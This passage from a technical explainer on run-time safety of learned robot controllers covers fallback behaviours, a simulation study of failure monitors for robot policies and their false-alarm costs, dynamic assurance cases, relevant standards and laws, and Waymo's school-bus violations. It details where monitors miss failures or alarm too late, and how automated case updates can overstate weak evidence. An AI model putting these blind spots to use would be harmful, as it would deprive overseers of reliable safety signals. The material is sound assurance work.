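A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area as the fallback for an aircraft, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The delivery robot can stop, but it might then block a fire door or the path of an emergency team. The pharmacy arm might freeze while holding an open vial at an angle.

A stationary robot obeys the hospital's speed rule, so checking that rule does not reveal this problem. Engineers therefore have to include the other hazards in the property that the fallback must maintain. They might require the robot to keep doorways clear, and to roll slowly out of one before it stops. The fallback then takes longer and needs more room, so the decision module has to switch to it earlier.

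ASTM allows several recovery functions for such reasons. Jäger and colleagues tested two fallbacks in simulation, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that recovered sooner. Having both gave the advanced controller slightly more freedom. The robot strayed 0.44 m on average before the decision module switched to a fallback, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one was available.

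### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Even a correct alarm may not help. If the pharmacy arm has already knocked a vial out of reach, stopping it can save time but cannot rescue the attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this by trying different responses from exactly the same moment in a simulator:

1. Run the policy normally and save the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
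2. Restore a saved state and let the policy continue, with small random disturbances to its movements.
3. Restore the same state and run a fixed recovery script, in which the arm pauses, may lower and release the object, and backs away before the policy resumes.
4. Repeat each response 4 times, or 16 times in borderline cases, and make a cautious estimate of its chance of success.
5. Calculate the cost of a third response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again.

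The researchers tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, mainly on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions of the LIBERO tasks. They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and tried 128,340 continuations. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states, and all reproduced the original joint movements exactly.

A state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on LIBERO-Plus, only 14 had a saved state that was recoverable by simply continuing. With the recovery script, 33 did, and 34 had a state that was recoverable by at least one of the two responses. The remaining 32 had no recoverable saved state, not even the earliest.

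The script did not help every model. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with each response. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with extra noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87.

In failed runs that had both an alarm and a state from which continuing could succeed, every real monitor raised more than half of its alarms too late, after the last such state. This is not strong evidence against the monitors, because random alarms were also late about 73% of the time for OpenVLA-OFT.

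### The cost of false alarms

A good predictor of failure can still be a poor guide to when to stop a run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count a reset as one unit and a typical successful run as 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm wastes a run that would have succeeded and adds a reset and a new attempt.

Let p be the fraction of runs that fail, d the fraction of failures the monitor detects, S the saving from each detected failure and L the loss from each false alarm. Acting on alarms reduces the cost only if the false-alarm rate is below

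f* = p·d·S / ((1 − p)·L)

In RESCUE, S is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps saved. L is the cost of the reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from the start, minus the time saved by ending the good run early.

The table shows this per 1,000 attempts for a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper stops making progress. The counts and totals are calculated from the paper's rates.

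| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 121 of 137 | 59 of 114 |
| Saving from each | 0.09 resets | 0.08 resets |
| Total saving | 11 resets | 5 resets |
| False alarms | 63 | 62 |
| Loss from each | 1.24 resets | 1.20 resets |
| Total loss | 78 resets | 75 resets |
| Highest affordable false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor added 0.0835 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.139. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in at most about 3% of good runs for OpenVLA-OFT, or about 2% for π0.5.

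Other monitors had the same problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested their real monitors on five measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of 75 tests. But in the 15 matching cost comparisons, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening. Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not establish a benefit on the two main sets of runs. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

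Monitors can help when failures are common. With the weakened policy, a monitor similar to SAFE reduced the number of resets per task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in an evaluation where 34% of runs failed.

These results apply to failures that waste only time. All 262 failures ended at the time limit, and the cost model includes no broken objects or injuries. If the same calculation is extended to include damage, the OpenVLA-OFT monitor would break even if each failure caused damage worth about 0.6 resets and every correct alarm prevented it. A spilled vial of an expensive drug could easily cost more than that. The pharmacy would need to estimate its own costs and run tests on a real arm before it used RESCUE's result to justify turning a monitor off.

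### How interventions change the evidence

RESCUE could compare responses to an alarm because a simulator can return to the same moment and try each one. In a real hospital corridor, staff see the result of only one response. If the robot brakes and nobody is hurt, they cannot tell whether the alarm prevented a collision or interrupted a harmless delivery.

Suppose the robot completes 3,000 deliveries without a violation, but the fallback intervenes in 60 of them. The upper bound of about 0.1% then applies to the robot with its fallback. Without the fallback, the policy might have broken the rule in anywhere from none to all of those 60 deliveries, so its failure rate over the 3,000 deliveries could have been anything from 0 to 2%.

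Interventions also distort the data used to improve the monitor. Suppose 100 runs of the pharmacy arm would have failed, and the monitor stops 95 of them in time. If staff record those 95 as successes, the next monitor will learn from 95 runs in which the warning signs preceded success and only 5 in which they preceded failure, so it will probably learn to ignore the signs. If staff leave out the 95 runs, the remaining runs will mostly be ones that were easy for the old monitor, and a threshold calibrated on them may be wrong for the difficult runs.

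A learning policy has a similar problem. If it proposes 0.8 m/s, the fallback brakes, and the log records the safe outcome as a result of that proposal, the policy may learn that driving fast towards people is harmless. The log must therefore include both the proposed command and the one the robot carried out. Even with accurate logs, the policy learns less about its own commands if the fallback often replaces them, as happened with the quadrotor.

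Könighofer and colleagues report that enforcing safety can improve learning when safe behaviour also earns more reward. They describe one method that records each corrected action so that the learner can revisit the situation. Damare and colleagues' design retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control.

### Recovering what the alarm hid

**Replay in simulation.** The hospital can reconstruct an interrupted delivery in a simulator and let the policy continue. Running several replays with different visitor movements would give an estimate of the probability of a violation. But RESCUE began with a simulator's complete state, whereas the hospital has only sensor records. The estimate would depend on how closely the simulated visitors behave like real ones, and the replay would omit any visitor the sensors missed.

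A monitor in **shadow mode** records its alarms but doesn't act on them, so every run continues as it would have without the monitor. Liu and colleagues used this mode in their real-robot tests. It is acceptable for a new monitor on the pharmacy arm if a failure only causes a delay. The delivery robot's existing fallback would have to stay active, and its interventions would still hide how some runs would have ended without them.

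**Random intervention.** If an alarm leads only to a brief pause, the pharmacy could act on a random half of the alarms and ignore the rest. Suppose it ignores 50 alarms and 8 of those runs fail. Then about 16% of alarms are real, with a 95% interval of 7% to 29%. In later calibration, each of these 50 runs can count twice, once for itself and once for a similar run that the pharmacy interrupted.

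Shadow mode cannot show how people would react to the intervention. A recording may show that a visitor walked past the moving robot without trouble, but not whether the visitor would have tripped over it if it had braked.

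## How do run-time results enter the argument that a robot is safe enough to use?

A hospital deciding whether to keep its delivery robot has proofs, test results, monitor verdicts and a log of interventions. It can combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

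### A small case for the delivery robot

Suppose the only hazard is that the robot might hit someone. The hospital's engineers argue that it is safe enough if it detects people, can stop for them, and rarely breaks the speed rule in practice:

- **Main claim: the robot is safe enough to deliver medicines on the day wards.**
  - **It detects people in time.**
    - Tests with staged encounters before deployment
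    - Laser readings that reveal people the camera network missed *(from operation)*
  - **It can slow down and stop in time.**
    - A proof that the override works if the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s²
    - Brake measurements during each delivery *(from operation)*
  - **It breaks the speed rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries.**
    - The monitor's record for the current policy *(from operation)*
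    - Staged violations that show how many the monitor misses

The claims about detection and braking explain why the robot should be safe. Checking the claim about the speed rule tests whether the robot behaves safely in practice, so it may reveal a problem the engineers did not think of.

Each piece of evidence has its own conditions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* advises engineers to test a learned model on data kept separate from the training data and to cover all the defined operating scenarios.

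A static assurance case describes the evidence available when the robot went into service. In a dynamic assurance case, software links claims to monitors, so support for a claim can rise or fall while the robot is in use.

### When a monitored assumption fails

Suppose the measured braking deceleration on one ward falls to 0.4 m/s² because a cleaner has just mopped the floor. The proof no longer applies on that ward, so neither the claim that the robot can stop in time nor the main claim is supported there. The claim about detecting people is unaffected. The record of incident-free deliveries is still accurate, but it cannot replace the proof if most of those deliveries were on dry floors.

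The engineers should decide in advance what happens next:

1. The robot immediately limits its speed to just below 0.3 m/s. It then obeys the speed rule without having to brake. Its braking distance is about 0.11 m even on the wet floor, compared with 0.32 m at full speed on a dry one.
2. The ward staff receive a message that deliveries will be slow, and can close the ward to the robot.
3. A safety engineer reviews the measurements. If cleaners mop the floor every morning, the engineer has to repeat the proof with weaker brakes or keep the speed limit.

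The speed limit gives the hospital a narrower claim that it can still support. Waymo did something similar in 2026, when its software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

### Tools that keep a case up to date

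An early attempt to build such cases came from the Assured Autonomy programme, which also partly funded the taxiing-aircraft demonstration and was run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe software tools intended to make the safety argument a "dynamic, operational concept" in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers use the tools to model a robot, collect data in simulation, train its networks and assemble the assurance case. The tools also record where each experiment's data came from, which helps engineers work out which version of the robot a result applies to.

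With each trained network, engineers can build an assurance monitor that checks whether new inputs resemble the training data. One version works as follows:

1. A second network compresses the camera image and reconstructs it several times, with small random variations.
2. The monitor compares the reconstruction errors with those for a set of calibration images.
3. If many of the errors are unusually large, a running score rises. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

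Karsai and colleagues tested a run-time monitor on a simulated car that had to brake from 90–100 km/h and stop 1 to 3 m from an obstacle. They trained the perception network with rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100, then tested whether the monitor detected a change in the weather. In simulation, they report few false alarms and short detection delays. An alarm means that the earlier test results may not apply to the current image. The simulated rain affected only the images. Real rain would also weaken the brakes, undermining two parts of the safety argument at once.

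Abeywickrama and colleagues connect the argument to formal verification. Their 2025 framework covers the period before deployment, normal operation, and later changes to the system. It reopens a claim if a monitor detects a broken assumption or a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update or a persistent alarm, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then choose which evidence to replace first, based on its importance for safety and an earlier estimate of the cost.

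Only the pre-deployment part exists so far. The case study is the nuclear inspection robot mentioned earlier, which slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. A model checker examined the 209 states in a model of the software that enforces these limits and proved that the model can never get stuck. A second model checker, PRISM, calculated the probabilities of events such as the robot entering a forbidden zone.

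When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results and add the details of run-time monitors by hand. The researchers have not yet implemented those monitors, so the study does not show how well the framework would handle alarms from a working robot.

The October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* focuses on the connections between learned and conventional components. It proposes a contract for each connection that lists the conditions a component needs and the requirements its output should meet. For example, a perception network would report its confidence that an object is a pedestrian and the conditions under which that estimate is reliable. If those conditions did not hold, it would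 have to report "unknown" or a degraded status.

For the delivery robot, a contract might guarantee distance errors below 0.2 m if the corridor is bright enough. A light sensor could check the brightness, and the assurance case would show which claims depend on that condition. The agenda recommends revising contracts as the model, its training data and the evidence from operation change. It also identifies two open research problems, how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to certify a system throughout its life.

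Zheng and colleagues also describe reliability as a continuing process rather than a one-time certification. They suggest that developers document each system's operating assumptions, monitoring capabilities, fallback behaviour and known limitations.

### What standards and laws require

UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It covers the whole argument for a product's safety, whereas ASTM F3269 addresses protecting an aircraft during a flight. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. The hospital's indicator could be the share of people the laser scanner detects but the camera network misses. If that share exceeds the chosen threshold, the claim about detecting people is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

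The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must have a written plan for this post-market monitoring and report serious incidents to the authorities. A system that keeps learning after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one. The Act as published in 2024 applied the high-risk rules to AI safety components in machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the current date and its treatment of machinery.

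The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

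An independent body must also assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This gives the delivery robot's manufacturer a reason to separate the navigation policy from the override. The learned policy may not count as a safety function if a conventional laser scanner and verified software stop the robot, but a trained network that the robot relies on to detect people and slow down for them probably does. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether it covers a network that stays fixed after training.

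### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. School Transportation News reported that the Austin school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to record drivers who fail to stop. Those cameras later recorded driverless Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

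Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company established the cause only in October, when engineers investigated an increase in such events.

In September a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports in its opening record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin school district to review its bus videos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations in the videos; its bus drivers had not reported any.

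On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The new software stopped cars from prioritizing moving out of a bus's way over staying still. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The district complained that five violations came after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place (School Bus Fleet quotes the complaint). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

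In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions and 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November.

The company responded differently to a later fault that let cars enter closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. In November 2026 it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

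The violations continued, and at least one had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

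School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than the evidence, because the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The board later added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

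In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

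Human drivers break this law too. Officials in Austin said human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations recorded that school year. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus, and even a favourable comparison would not show that the fix worked.

Waymo's own monitoring found an event three days before the first related citation, but finding an event is different from recognising that a safety claim is no longer true. If Waymo had required a review of its claim about school buses after any illegal pass, that review could have started on 22 September, provided that someone classified the event correctly.

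The January incident shows the limits of internal monitoring more clearly. A monitor that accepted the remote assistant's answer would have recorded no active school bus and therefore no violation. The bus had its own cameras, which did not depend on the car's software or the assistant. The hospital could similarly check its robot's record against independent corridor cameras, but someone would have to review the footage, and corridors without cameras would remain unchecked.

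### Can automatic updates make weak evidence look strong?

One objection to dynamic assurance cases is that they can make weak evidence look strong. If the delivery robot and its monitor both miss patients in pale gowns, the software could still mark the claim of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 deliveries as supported after 3,000 deliveries with no recorded violations. A manager who sees only the main claim may not realise that the monitor could not have detected the most important failures.

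Formal results can cause the same problem. One PRISM property in the study by Abeywickrama and colleagues is described as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter caution mode. The formula as printed is

P ≥ 1 [ F ( rad = 1 & sw = 1 ) ]

The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in caution mode while the radiation is at warning level. A robot that ignored an earlier warning could still satisfy it. Software can correctly copy the result into an assurance case and still attach it to a claim that the result does not prove. The plug-in links each claim to its formula, so a careful reviewer could find the mistake.

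Supporters of dynamic cases can reply that a static case is not necessarily more reliable. If nobody updates it, it may still cite brake tests from a dry floor after conditions have changed. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and prone to error. They propose automatic updates for claims with little effect on safety, and human review for the most important ones.

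A sensible further restriction is to let software withdraw support for a safety claim automatically but require a person to restore or strengthen that support. A false alarm might then slow the robot unnecessarily, but a run of deliveries with no recorded violations could not raise its speed limit without a review. The reviewer should see which policy produced the record, how many violations the monitor is known to miss, and whether any evidence came from an independent source. The review would not help much if reviewers received so many updates that they approved them without reading them.

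People also need to review the safety case for missing claims. A driverless car's safety case could contain strong evidence that the car stops for school buses and that it avoids blocking them, but no claim about which rule takes priority when they conflict. More data could strengthen both claims without revealing the conflict, until someone investigates a violation that neither claim explains.
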